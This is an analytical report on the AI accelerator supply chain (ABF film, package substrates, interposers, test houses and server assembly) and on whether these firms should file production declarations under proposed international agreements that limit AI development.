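# Substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers in AI hardware declarations

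## How an AI accelerator is made and which steps draft agreements cover

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for the arithmetic that AI models require. The package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with stacks of fast memory beside them. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of accelerators at once. The international agreements that researchers have proposed to limit dangerous AI development therefore rely largely on controlling this hardware, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

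Controlling AI chips starts with counting them. Chips already in use are hard to count. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but could assign the rest only to China or to a mixed group of smaller and unknown owners. New chips are easier to count because they all come out of factories, which can report them. A production declaration is a regular report in which a firm tells an inspecting body about its sites, capacity, output and shipments. A firm or site that has to file one is called a declarant.

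Most proposals would place some form of a duty to declare on the plants that make the logic dies, the plants that make the memory, and the advanced packaging plants that join the two. These are the core declarants. The drafts written so far mostly leave open whether the outer firms should also have to declare. These firms are the makers of package substrates, of the insulating film inside them and of interposers, the test houses, and the companies that mount finished accelerators on boards and build them into servers.

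### From silicon wafer to server rack

This section follows an accelerator with two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, roughly the layout of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia designs it with specialised layout software and some circuit blocks licensed from other companies, then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. For most accelerators the foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Over some months, the foundry's fabrication plant, or fab, makes several dozen copies of the logic die on each blank silicon wafer. Testers probe every die before a saw separates them. Some dies fail, and the share that works is called the yield, which only the foundry and its customer know at first hand.

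SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a separate production stream. They turn wafers into finished stacks, each made of several memory dies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which follows an accelerator from Nvidia's design to the finished system, treats memory capacity, yield and packaging as no less important than the compute die.

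The contacts on these parts are too small and too close together to solder directly onto a circuit board, so two other parts go in between. The interposer is a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries signals between the logic dies and the memory. A foundry, often the same company that does the packaging, makes it from a wafer that needs much less processing than the logic wafer did. The package substrate sits below the interposer and is a small multilayer board that spreads the fine contacts out to a spacing that suits a circuit board. Specialist substrate makers build it up from copper and an insulating film called ABF, and ship it with no silicon on it.

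Packaging plants assemble the dies, memory stacks, interposers and substrates into finished chips. In the dominant process, TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines set the dies and memory stacks on a wafer of interposers, cut the wafer up, and mount each piece on a substrate. Each packaged chip uses two dies, eight memory stacks, one interposer and one substrate. If the bonding fails, good parts are wasted along with the bad one. Outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) do some of this work for foundries and chip designers. Because each chip uses a fixed number of each part, an inspector can cross-check one supplier's figures against another's.

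In final test, each packaged chip goes into a socket, and a machine runs electrical checks on it at different temperatures to class it as a pass, a lower grade or a reject. The packaging company may do this itself or send the chips to an OSAT or a specialist test house. Testing adds no material to the chip, but the number of working accelerators in a batch is unknown until it is finished.

After that the chip enters ordinary electronics manufacturing. A contract manufacturer mounts it on a circuit board with the parts that supply its power, then puts several such boards into a server with general-purpose processors, network adapters and cooling. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* gives Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron as examples. Increasingly, factories ship whole racks. Nvidia sells one that works as a single machine with 72 of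 its chips, so one missing crate can mean dozens of missing accelerators. The rack then goes to a data centre, where monitoring shifts from production to use.

### What a production declaration contains

A memory maker would have to list its plants and the step each performs. For each plant, it would state how many memory stacks the lines can finish in a month and how many they did finish. It would then report how many of those stacks went to each packaging plant, how many are in the warehouse and how many were scrapped. A substrate maker could fill in the same form for substrates, and a test house could fill it in for chips received, passed and rejected.

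No draft agreement contains this form. The closest provision covers finished chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its Article V requires states to place every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility they have declared to the coalition's technical body, the CTB. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Each state then gives the CTB a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and interconnections, and renews it at least every 90 days.

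Two rules in that article would matter a good deal if the annexes extended them to production. The first requires a state to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and to get the CTB's approval. A packaged accelerator commonly changes hands several times between the packaging plant and the data centre, and each transfer would require a notice. Firms can file notices in advance, but the rule would still burden a factory that ships daily. The second rule treats broken and defective chips as working ones until the CTB has certified their destruction. Production creates rejects all the time, and somebody would have to supervise their scrapping unless plants were allowed to simply write them off, which would give plants an obvious way to hide diverted chips.

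Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on arms control to sketch a hypothetical regime, which Baker says is not a policy suggestion. Under its "accountancy reporting", cutting-edge fabs would account for their AI chips and chip-making machines, and certain facilities further up the supply chain would also account for the machines. Inspectors would monitor procurement at those upstream facilities, perhaps with cameras and permanent posts at the gates of the most centralised suppliers.

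A declaration can be checked by inspection or by comparing it with a supplier's or customer's declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes inventory audits and inspections of fabs to confirm that they have the capacity they claim and are not producing or distributing chips without authorisation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) adds the inspection of sample chips, possibly midway through production, to see whether they have the mechanisms an agreement requires. Comparing declarations is possible only if the supplier or customer also files one.

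### Why the duty usually falls on fabs, memory makers and packaging plants

The simplest reason is that so few firms and plants carry out these steps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures the concentration of each step by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory, with three makers, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC has about 90 percent of it. Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate new cutting-edge AI chips, few enough for an inspecting body to know each one.

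These plants also handle goods that inspectors can recognise. Some of the lines that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that current AI chips stand out for their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Inspectors can use these features to identify a finished package, or a logic die if they have its design file. The features are much less help with a bare substrate, which has neither memory nor circuits and may resemble the substrate of some other large processor.

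Fabricators see the design too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes enlisting the few companies that can make cutting-edge chips, such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, to check that new chips do not advance in ways an agreement forbids, since these companies have considerable insight into what they are making. Test houses also learn something about a chip's performance. A substrate maker learns little beyond the package's size and contact layout.

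Scher and colleagues warn against overstating how narrow the supply chain is, and mention China's emerging domestic chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Concentration makes declarations easy to collect, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Where one company fabricates the logic, makes many of the interposers and does nine-tenths of the packaging, three of the entries an inspector would like to compare may all come from that company's records.

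### What Article VI covers

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers production. It is meant to ensure that the CTB tracks all new AI chips immediately and until they are installed in declared clusters, and that no unmonitored supply chain develops. Monitoring starts with fabrication. The listed activities are the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Monitoring also extends to "key inputs" to chip production. The article leaves the exact set of activities, the definitions of a production facility and relevant hardware, and the methods of monitoring to an annex that has not been written.

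Two of the listed terms, "assembly" and "testing", are ambiguous. In the semiconductor trade, "assembly" usually means putting a die into its package, and on that reading the article does not cover circuit boards or any later step. But in the commentary the drafters recommend starting with memory, logic dies and later steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly, which suggests a broader meaning. "Testing" could mean probing dies on the wafer, the final test of the packaged chip, or both. The commentary's only example of a key input is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which prints the finest patterns on a wafer. Neither the article nor the commentary mentions substrates or interposers.

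| Step | Kind of firm | Position under Article VI |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Foundry | Listed |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory maker | Listed |
| Interposer | Foundry or packaging company | Unnamed; possibly a key input |
| Package substrate and ABF film | Substrate maker, film maker | Unnamed; possibly a key input |
| Packaging | Foundry or OSAT | Listed |
| Final test | Packaging company, OSAT or test house | Listed, if "testing" includes it |
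| Board, server and rack | Contract manufacturer | Listed, if "assembly" has the meaning that the commentary suggests |

The draft very probably already covers test houses and probably covers server assemblers. Whether it covers interposer and substrate makers depends on how two words are read and on an annex that has not been written.

That annex matters because, under the article's second paragraph, AI chip production must stop at any facility where tracking and monitoring is not feasible or has not been put into practice. Production may resume once the CTB declares the measures acceptable. The second condition is stricter in practice, because even a plant that is willing and easy to monitor must halt its AI work until inspectors have set up the monitoring. Each kind of firm the annex adds is therefore another point where accelerator production can stop, and all plants of that kind will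 be waiting for the same inspectors on the day the rule takes effect.

The effect of a halt would differ from firm to firm. Halting a packaging plant would do what the drafters want, because an accelerator can't be made without a package. A substrate is not an AI chip, so the paragraph applies to a substrate plant only if the annex defines the plant as an AI chip production facility. If the annex classes substrates as a key input instead, the CTB monitors the plant but has no express power under this paragraph to stop it. Under the stricter definition, halting one of several suppliers would shift orders to its monitored competitors, which gives suppliers a useful incentive to cooperate. But halting the sole supplier of some film or grade of substrate would stop accelerator production everywhere, including in states that have complied with every rule.

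A halt at an interposer maker has much the same effect as one at the packaging plant it supplies. A halt at a test house does little good, because the chips that reach it are already made and probably work. Packaged, untested accelerators would remain in storage, and a buyer who wants chips outside the agreement could test them himself. Halting server assemblers also does little good, since they receive chips already tested. Two other provisions apply to these last steps. The first paragraph requires each chip to be followed until installation, and the fourth bans any sale or transfer that the CTB has not authorised and tracked, although transfers among member states have a presumption of approval.

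The seventh paragraph lets the agreement's Executive Council cap the total annual production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile them and then withdraw. A cap requires agreement on the stage of production at which chips are counted. Counting logic dies gives too high a figure, because some will be lost in packaging. Counting packaged chips is more accurate, but only final test gives the number of working accelerators, which is an argument for a declaration from whoever runs that test.

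### How far the other proposals go

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, plus the 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Three include fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. Only two include both. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and two include a cap on production.

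The numbers show only that the proposals favour tracking chips over inspecting factories, because a mark in the comparison means that a proposal has at least one policy of the given type, however brief. The categories include inspections of fabs but not of packaging plants, test houses or server factories. Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar policies under one heading, so a proposal could mention such inspections without the table showing them.

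Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, together with controls on transfers and on fabs, would today be technically enough to keep new chips under control. Their fallback is a halt in production, feasible because the world has only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities, HBM producers and suppliers of extreme-ultraviolet machines. The argument is persuasive for a halt. Every advanced accelerator has to pass through those few plants, and shutting one indispensable step is enough, so stopping production doesn't require declarations from substrate makers. Getting an honest count while production continues is harder. If a packaging plant ships 100,000 accelerators and declares 95,000, inspectors need someone else's figures to reveal the gap, and the firms that supplied the plant's substrates or tested its output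 are among the few that have them. The comparison also considers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which are a large part of the difficulty of adding each declarant.

### Firms beyond the fab in the verification literature

Scher and Thiergart come closest to proposing a duty that would cover substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers, though none of their relevant entries names these firms. They propose a registry in which "key parts" of the chip supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. The parts would be chosen after a thorough assessment of current bottlenecks and crucial actors, so a substrate maker would qualify when substrates are scarce but might not when they are plentiful. They also propose chain of custody, in which firms along the supply chain would document each transfer and period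 of storage of components. Taken literally, that includes interposers and substrates. Yet they list the tracking of raw materials and component parts as a separate measure, rate its feasibility as medium with one to three years of preparation, and leave the details to future work. They also doubt whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They mention the steps after the fab only in a parenthetical remark that chips undergo further development before they reach a data centre.

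*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes declarations from organisations that own or use computing power on a large scale, chiefly AI developers and cloud companies. Chipmakers would not file these declarations, but the paper also proposes verifying the chain of custody of accelerators. Inspectors would draw random samples of chips and confirm the location and owner of each, from manufacture to destruction, possibly with the help of cameras and hard-to-forge identifiers.

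If 1% of the chips on a list have gone missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspector can only sample from the list, so even a larger sample will not find an accelerator that the factory never recorded. Chain of custody therefore depends on a complete first entry, and Baker and colleagues do not specify in their account of the mechanism which plant makes it. The fab could record dies, the packaging plant could record packages, or the test house could record working chips with serial numbers. Baker and colleagues also mention information from data centre suppliers, which could include server assemblers, but they place it among the supplementary measures that are too narrow or too easy to circumvent to complete any part of verification by themselves.

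*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls verification of the chip supply network important for many of the agreements it studies. It suggests tracking equipment and materials, such as lithography machines, to find every relevant fab. It goes no further, citing limited space and the heavy attention the subject has already received, and refers readers to general introductions to the chip industry. That passage does not mention substrate makers, test houses or assemblers. The paper does raise an objection that any wider duty to declare has to answer. TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect companies and their home states to intensely resist mutual verification of how advanced chips are designed and made. A declaration of quantities reveals far less than an inspector on the production line would see,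 but it still gives away information a competitor would pay for, such as capacity, yield and the names of customers.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) leave the same gap in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Upstream, they would control equipment and materials such as silicon wafers. They would also track shipments downstream through manufacturers and distributors, which they consider technologically ready. They rate fab inspections as only medium in readiness, meaning that real-world use would still take significant effort, whereas Scher and Thiergart had thought such inspections highly feasible within a year. The scales are not identical, but Scher co-wrote both papers, so the lower rating is worth taking seriously. If inspecting fewer than 20 well-known fabs takes significant effort, inspecting a longer list of less familiar plants will take more.

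These works focus on the machines that make the chips and the data centres that run them. Most cover the steps in between only with the words "packaging", "testing" and "assembly". This may be an oversight or a sensible choice to keep the list of declarants short. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentration of the supply chain an asset that governments should preserve, partly because fewer facilities would then need monitoring. Each kind of firm added to the list reduces that advantage, but it may also give the inspecting body an independent count of chips or let it monitor a place where they could be diverted. Some of the firms in these middle steps can offer one of these benefits, and others can offer neither. The case for including each kind of firm therefore depends on what it adds and how much extra monitoring it requires.

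## ABF film and package substrates

Package substrates and the insulating film inside them come from separate industries. One company makes nearly all the film and sells it to a larger group of substrate makers in several countries. An agreement could require declarations from either industry alone, and inspectors would learn quite different things from each.

### How a factory builds a substrate

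The factory starts with the core, the stiff sheet in the middle of the finished board. It soaks woven glass cloth in resin, half-cures the resin, and presses the sheets together with copper under heat, so that the resin flows around the copper and hardens. A mechanical drill makes holes through the core, and copper plating in the holes connects the two faces. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, the factory adds thin insulating layers to both sides only after finishing the core.

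Factories work on large panels and cut them into single substrates at the end. Each side of a panel measures 510 mm or more, according to ULVAC (2016), a Japanese maker of production equipment. A press applies ABF film to both faces of the panel under vacuum to keep out air bubbles, and heat hardens the film. A laser then burns small holes through the film to the copper below. Copper fills or lines each hole to form a vertical connection called a via. In 2022 the University of Tokyo, which was working with Ajinomoto's film subsidiary on finer drilling, put the usual diameter at about 40 micrometres, narrower than most human hairs.

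The next steps make the wiring. I-Connect007's *Metallization for Semi-Additive Processing of Build-Up Dielectric Materials, Part I* describes how one chemical treatment cleans the holes and roughens the film so that copper will stick, and another deposits a very thin coat of copper over the whole surface. The factory covers this coat with a light-sensitive layer, opens channels in the layer where the wires will run, and uses an electric current to fill them with copper. It then strips the light-sensitive layer and briefly etches the panel to remove the thin coat between the wires. The Austrian substrate maker AT&S lists nearly the same steps for a related process.

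One round of this work adds one layer of film and wiring to each side, so a substrate with 18 film layers needs nine rounds. Cameras check the wiring between rounds, because the next layer of film permanently covers any fault. After the last round, the factory adds a protective coating and the contacts for the chip, then cuts up the panel. It tests each substrate for broken or touching wires, which gives it an exact count of good substrates.

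An accelerator's substrate is made by the same process as a PC processor's, but it is much larger and has more layers. Counterpoint Research estimates that one advanced AI chip uses about ten times as much ABF as a traditional PC chip. The newest substrates are more than 100 mm on a side and have 20 to over 40 layers. The larger size and additional layers make faults more likely, and Counterpoint Research reports lower yields for AI-grade substrates but gives no figure.

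Yields fall as substrates get larger and gain layers because they contain more film in which flaws can occur. If flaws occur at random and a 40 × 40 mm substrate with six film layers has 0.02 flaws on average, about 98% of these substrates would have none. An 80 × 80 mm substrate with 18 film layers contains 12 times as much film, so it would have 0.24 flaws on average, and only about 79% would have none. These figures are illustrative, because real flaws cluster and factories learn to avoid them. Some new designs also build small electrical components into the substrate, and one bad component is enough to ruin the whole package.

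### The film maker

ABF comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that looked for industrial uses for the by-products of its seasonings. Ajinomoto's *Sprinting a marathon* says that a processor maker asked the company in 1996 to develop an insulating film to replace inks that dried slowly and attracted impurities. The film went on sale in 1999.

Ajinomoto has over 95% of the ABF film market, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), which summarizes a company briefing from September. *ABF(味之素增材膜)*, by GII, which sells market reports, puts the share of film made in Japan at 98.66%. Such an estimate can't support two decimal places, but the two figures are compatible if other Japanese firms make a few percent of the film.

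TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) lists two production sites, one in Kawasaki and one in Gunma Prefecture. Ajinomoto plans a third in Gifu Prefecture, where construction should begin in 2028 and production in 2032. An inspecting body would have few sites to visit, but the list may be incomplete, because according to Quartr's summary Ajinomoto makes only the varnish itself and outsources the other steps. The varnish is the liquid resin that becomes film after coating and drying. If contractors do the coating, the film is finished in factories Ajinomoto doesn't own, and a declaration limited to its own sites would cover the varnish but not the film. To cover the film, the contractors would have to file too, or Ajinomoto would have to report on their behalf.

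A production declaration should also ask for both actual output and the output possible with the machines running around the clock. Ajinomoto can increase production by moving from one shift to several, so a capacity figure based on current working hours could be a half or a third of what its machines can make. TrendForce (2025) reported that the company plans to raise capacity by 50% by 2030, which looks modest beside the growth in substrates unless it also adds shifts.

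### The substrate makers

No single firm dominates substrates. The leading makers are Ibiden and Shinko in Japan; Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan; Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea; and AT&S in Austria. China also has makers, including Shennan Circuits and Shenzhen Fastprint.

The best recent market figures come from Taiwan's circuit board association and the research institute ITRI, as reported by I-Connect007. Sales of ABF substrates reached $7.72 billion in 2025, and firms headquartered in Taiwan had 41.3% of the market. For all chip substrates, including the simpler ones in phones and memory, Taiwan had 35.6%, South Korea 27.9% and Japan 22.7%.

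These figures have two limitations for anyone drawing up a list of declarants. They measure money, so one costly accelerator substrate counts for as much as a large batch of cheap ones. They also list each firm under the country of its headquarters, but inspectors have to visit plants. AT&S, for example, has factories in China and Malaysia as well as Austria.

The ranking of the leading countries has changed before. According to DIGITIMES, Japanese suppliers dominated in the early 2000s because the film came from Japan, and Taiwanese firms overtook them after investing heavily at home during the US-China trade war. An annex that named substrate firms would therefore need regular revision.

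Expansion plans from autumn 2026 give a partial list of plants. NVIDIA (2026) announced the agreement with Kinsus in a press release. The details in the table for the other three firms come from Wang's *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (2026), Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) and 杨's Chinese news report *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026).

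| Firm | Sites in the plans | Nvidia's part | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Ono, Japan | Prepayment of several billion dollars | Plant's capacity triples, with new output from early 2028 |
| Unimicron | Guangfu, Yangmei and Hukou, Taiwan | Prepayment to reserve capacity at Guangfu; reported backing for Hukou | New Guangfu output from the second quarter of 2027, full use by mid-2028 |
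| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Sejong and Busan, South Korea | Joint investment in dedicated lines | Some supply from existing lines at once; a significant share of the firm's capacity for Nvidia by 2028 |
| Kinsus | Taoyuan, Taiwan | Multiyear supply agreement | Capacity dedicated to Nvidia grows more than 3.5-fold, with the full addition due in the third quarter of 2028 |

Four firms account for seven sites, so the whole group probably runs well over a dozen plants that can make high-end substrates. Unimicron bought the Hukou site from the tyre maker Bridgestone in September 2026 for more than NT$10 billion, about $308 million. A declaration that listed only working substrate plants would omit this site, although the purchase is when an inspecting body could most easily ask what Unimicron plans to build there. A duty to declare planned sites would close that gap with little extra work.

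### Why film volume is a poor count of accelerators

Almost all the film comes from one company, but it is hard to estimate global accelerator production from that company's sales because the amount of film per chip varies so widely. The following figures are illustrative.

An 80 × 80 mm substrate with 18 layers of film uses about 0.115 m² of film, while a 40 × 40 mm substrate with six layers uses about 0.0096 m². One million square metres of film could therefore go into about 8.7 million of the large substrates or 104 million of the small ones, before any losses. An inspector who knew only the total film area could not tell whether it reflected heavy accelerator production or a good year for PCs.

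A total of a million square metres of film can yield at most 8.7 million large substrates. That limit is far too high to expose cheating, because the substrates of 5,000 undeclared accelerators would take about 576 m² of film, less than 0.06% of the total.

Film losses add to the uncertainty. The factory presses film onto the whole panel, including the parts it later cuts away. A 510 mm square panel holds 36 substrates that are 80 mm square, which cover 89% of it. If the substrates are 100 mm square, 25 fit as long as cuts and margins take up no more than 10 mm in each direction. Otherwise only 16 fit, and the film used per substrate rises by more than half. Scrapped panels and trial runs also use film.

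Ajinomoto could narrow the range by declaring the area of film it sells, broken down by grade and buyer. The company develops film for each customer, according to Quartr, and its president has spoken of joint development with end users, so it probably knows which grades it designed for large AI substrates. The declaration would remove most of the PC processors from the count, but a grade made for accelerators may also suit server processors or network switch chips.

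The substrate maker has a much better unit to count, the finished substrate. Each substrate fits only the package it was designed for, because its contacts have to meet those of the parts above it and the circuit board below. The customer therefore orders each design under a part number, the code that identifies it on drawings and invoices, and the factory bills for the good units it ships. If 100,000 substrates leave a plant under the part number of an accelerator, they can become at most 100,000 accelerators. An inspector can work out this limit without assumptions about layers, panels or scrap. The count would miss any package designed without a substrate.

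Part numbers also help where capacity figures are misleading. Nvidia wants to raise the substrate capacity for its products to 2.5 times the present level within three years. Suppose makers measured this capacity in film area, and the typical substrate grew from 80 mm with 18 film layers to 100 mm with 20. Each substrate would use 1.7 times as much film, so the expansion would yield only about 1.4 times as many substrates. Not all of them would go into accelerators. Evertiq reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics will also supply Nvidia with substrates for network switches.

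### What the two kinds of firm could declare

Ajinomoto could truthfully declare its sites and contractors, the varnish it makes, the film it sells by grade, and the address each shipment goes to. It could also report its stocks. Uncured resin hardens slowly even in cold storage, so large stocks would be unusual and inspectors could ask about them. Ajinomoto doesn't know how many substrates a customer cuts from a roll or how many of them work. It also can't know which finished chips contain its film or who owns them.

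A competitor would find this declaration useful, because film shipments show which substrate makers are growing and which are losing orders. Ajinomoto also has its own reasons for discretion, since its electronic materials business, most of it ABF, earned ¥54.6 billion in operating profit, 30% of the group's total, on sales of ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026. A form that asked for film area but not prices would at least protect the margin behind those figures.

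Substrate makers could also declare, for each plant, the part numbers in production, with size and layer count, and the quantities started, finished, scrapped, shipped and held in stock. They could name the customer and the delivery address. NVIDIA's statement that Kinsus will expand the capacity "dedicated to NVIDIA" shows that a maker can separate capacity by customer, at least where a contract reserves it.

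Substrate makers know much less about what happens next. A maker can see from the drawing that a package is large and has room for many memory stacks, but not how fast the finished chip will be. A chip designer can sell the same package in several grades, depending on how many circuits work or how many it switches off. The maker learns how many chips survived packaging only if the customer mentions it, and has no reason to know which data centre will run them. A substrate declaration should therefore leave performance and end user blank, because asking for either would invite guesses.

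The commercial harm from these declarations would fall mainly on chip designers. Substrates must arrive before packaging starts, so a list of part numbers and volumes would reveal early how many chips Nvidia or AMD planned to make, and the size of their unannounced products. A substrate maker that supplies both companies would also disclose both companies' plans in the same document. Designers would probably accept such a form only if the inspecting body kept it from other firms and governments.

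Makers could also lie. A plant could list accelerator substrates under the part number of a switch chip. Inspectors could catch this by comparing a few units with the declared drawing, since size and contact layout are easy to measure. They would find it harder to spot good units that the plant had recorded as scrap. Suppose a plant starts 1.25 million large substrates, declares a yield of 80% and reports one million shipped. If the true yield was 85%, it has another 62,500 to sell, and its film purchases still match its declaration. Supervised destruction of rejects would deal with that, but it would require an inspector or a camera at every plant.

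### The 2026 shortage

Demand for high-end substrates exceeded supply in 2026. Counterpoint Research put the gap at 20% and expected no output from newly built plants until 2027. It also expected makers to raise prices by 3% to 5% a quarter in the first half of 2026. Wang, writing in October, thought the gap would probably widen in 2027 and 2028.

Large buyers responded by reserving capacity years ahead. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August, Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies had reserved capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Nvidia's prepayments followed in October. AMD has invested in expanding supply, and Intel and Broadcom have offered to share the risk of expansion. Substrate makers have avoided committing all their capacity to one customer, because their lines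 would sit idle if that customer's sales fell.

Much of the shortage came from a special glass cloth, often called T-glass, used in the cores of high-end substrates. It expands very little when heated, which keeps a large board flat. I-Connect007 reports that supplies of the cloth remained tight, and that new suppliers first had to pass customers' qualification tests. By September, *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026) described the main constraint as moving to machinery.

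ABF itself was under less strain. It contains no glass fibre or copper foil, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*, and Ajinomoto expects to meet demand until 2030. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reports that the company told substrate makers to expect a 30% price rise from the third quarter of 2026. The increase is weak evidence of scarcity, because a supplier with over 95% of the market can raise prices without running short.

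A shortage makes undeclared supply of substrates somewhat easier to notice. When customers have paid for nearly every line in advance, a plant that diverts 50,000 substrates has to deliver 50,000 fewer to those customers, and a buyer who has prepaid billions will want to know why. An outsider who tries to place a large new order will also attract attention, because the main buyers know how much capacity exists. The same isn't true of ABF film, because Ajinomoto could fill an extra order by adding a shift, without reducing any other customer's supply.

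Even for substrates, the effect is limited. The buyer would notice the missing delivery, but the inspecting body would hear of it only if somebody had a duty to report it. Scarcity also gives honest firms reasons to order more than they need, hold extra stock and pay middlemen, which makes a smuggler's order look less strange. While several plants are expanding at once, outsiders have no settled figure for normal output.

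A successful agreement would also weaken the effect. If states capped accelerator production, the demand causing the shortage would fall just as the new lines opened in 2027 and 2028. Expensive idle equipment would give makers a strong reason to accept orders without asking many questions. The case for substrate declarations is therefore stronger in a glut than in a shortage, although the shortage drew attention to these firms.

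### Could film sales reveal an undeclared packaging plant?

Packaging plants receive finished substrates and don't buy film, so a secret plant would not appear on Ajinomoto's customer list. Inspectors looking for such a plant would do better to check the substrate makers' delivery addresses. A shipment of accelerator-sized substrates to an address that no packaging company has declared would be a direct lead, though the substrates may pass through a warehouse or trading company before reaching the plant.

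Film sales could reveal a hidden substrate plant. A state that wanted accelerators outside the agreement might build one because declared substrate makers report where their goods go. The plant would need film, and a film maker that develops its products with each customer would notice an unfamiliar buyer. A declared substrate maker might instead buy film for the hidden plant. Inspectors could then estimate from that maker's part numbers how much film it should have used, but uncertainty about yield would hide a good deal of diverted film. In the earlier example, a difference of five percentage points in yield was enough to conceal 62,500 substrates.

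DIGITIMES reported in late 2025 that Eternal Precision Mechanics had 95% of the market for the vacuum presses used with ABF. One declaration from the company, listing where each machine went, might locate hidden substrate plants at least as well as Ajinomoto's sales records, because a press lasts for years and is harder to resell quietly than a roll of film. Like those records, the declaration would be incomplete, since it would omit older or home-made presses.

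All of this depends on buyers having no other source of film. GII mentions rival makers that are developing films to work with existing production processes and trying to qualify them with customers. It also lists small amounts of production outside Japan. If Japan makes 98.66% of the film, the remaining 1.34% of a million square metres is 13,400 m². That would be enough for about 116,000 of the large substrates in the example if the film were good enough, so even a very small share of the world market could supply a secret programme of some size.

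It is less certain that film from Chinese makers is good enough for accelerators. Larger substrates with more layers have more faults, so a film that works in a six-layer PC substrate may give poor results in one with 18 layers. Commercial customers also insist on long qualification, which has protected Ajinomoto's position. But a government that wants chips whatever they cost can skip qualification and accept that half the substrates will fail. Poor film would make a secret programme slower and more expensive but probably would not stop it.

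Ajinomoto's records would be most useful against a firm or small state that has to import its film. They would be least useful against China, which has substrate makers and a strong reason to replace a Japanese monopoly. If an annex covers film makers, it should define the product as any build-up film for chip substrates, because ABF is one company's brand and a rule that named it would leave out every substitute.

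## Interposers and silicon bridges

An interposer carries the thousands of connections between a logic die and its high-bandwidth memory, which are too many for the coarser wiring of an ordinary substrate. Some newer designs replace the interposer with silicon bridges, slivers of silicon that sit only where two dies meet. Nearly all the companies that make interposers also run packaging plants, so a duty to declare interposers would add very few firms. The duty could still go out of date quickly, because chip designers are already moving some of the work to other factories.

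### The main designs

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, and TSMC's *CoWoS®* lists their sizes and production dates. The oldest version, CoWoS-S, has been in production since 2012 and uses one large piece of silicon as its interposer. Copper-filled holes through the silicon carry power and signals down to the substrate. A lithography machine can print only about 830 mm² in one exposure, an area chipmakers call a reticle, so TSMC joins several exposures to make a bigger interposer. The largest CoWoS-S interposer is 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm².

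CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with copper wiring in a polymer. This organic layer bends a little, which protects the solder joints, but its lines can be no finer than 2 micrometres. CoWoS-L, which followed in 2024, has an organic layer across the whole package, with silicon bridges inside it where neighbouring dies need the densest connections. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use CoWoS-L, which now reaches 5.5 reticles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*.

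Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) uses silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of an interposer. Adhesive holds the bridges in a cavity in the substrate, and further layers of insulation and copper cover them. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) describes substrate manufacturing as the only difference from standard package assembly. The finest wiring is already inside the substrate when it reaches the packaging plant. Intel has made EMIB in high volume since 2017. A newer version, EMIB-T, also sends power up through the bridges.

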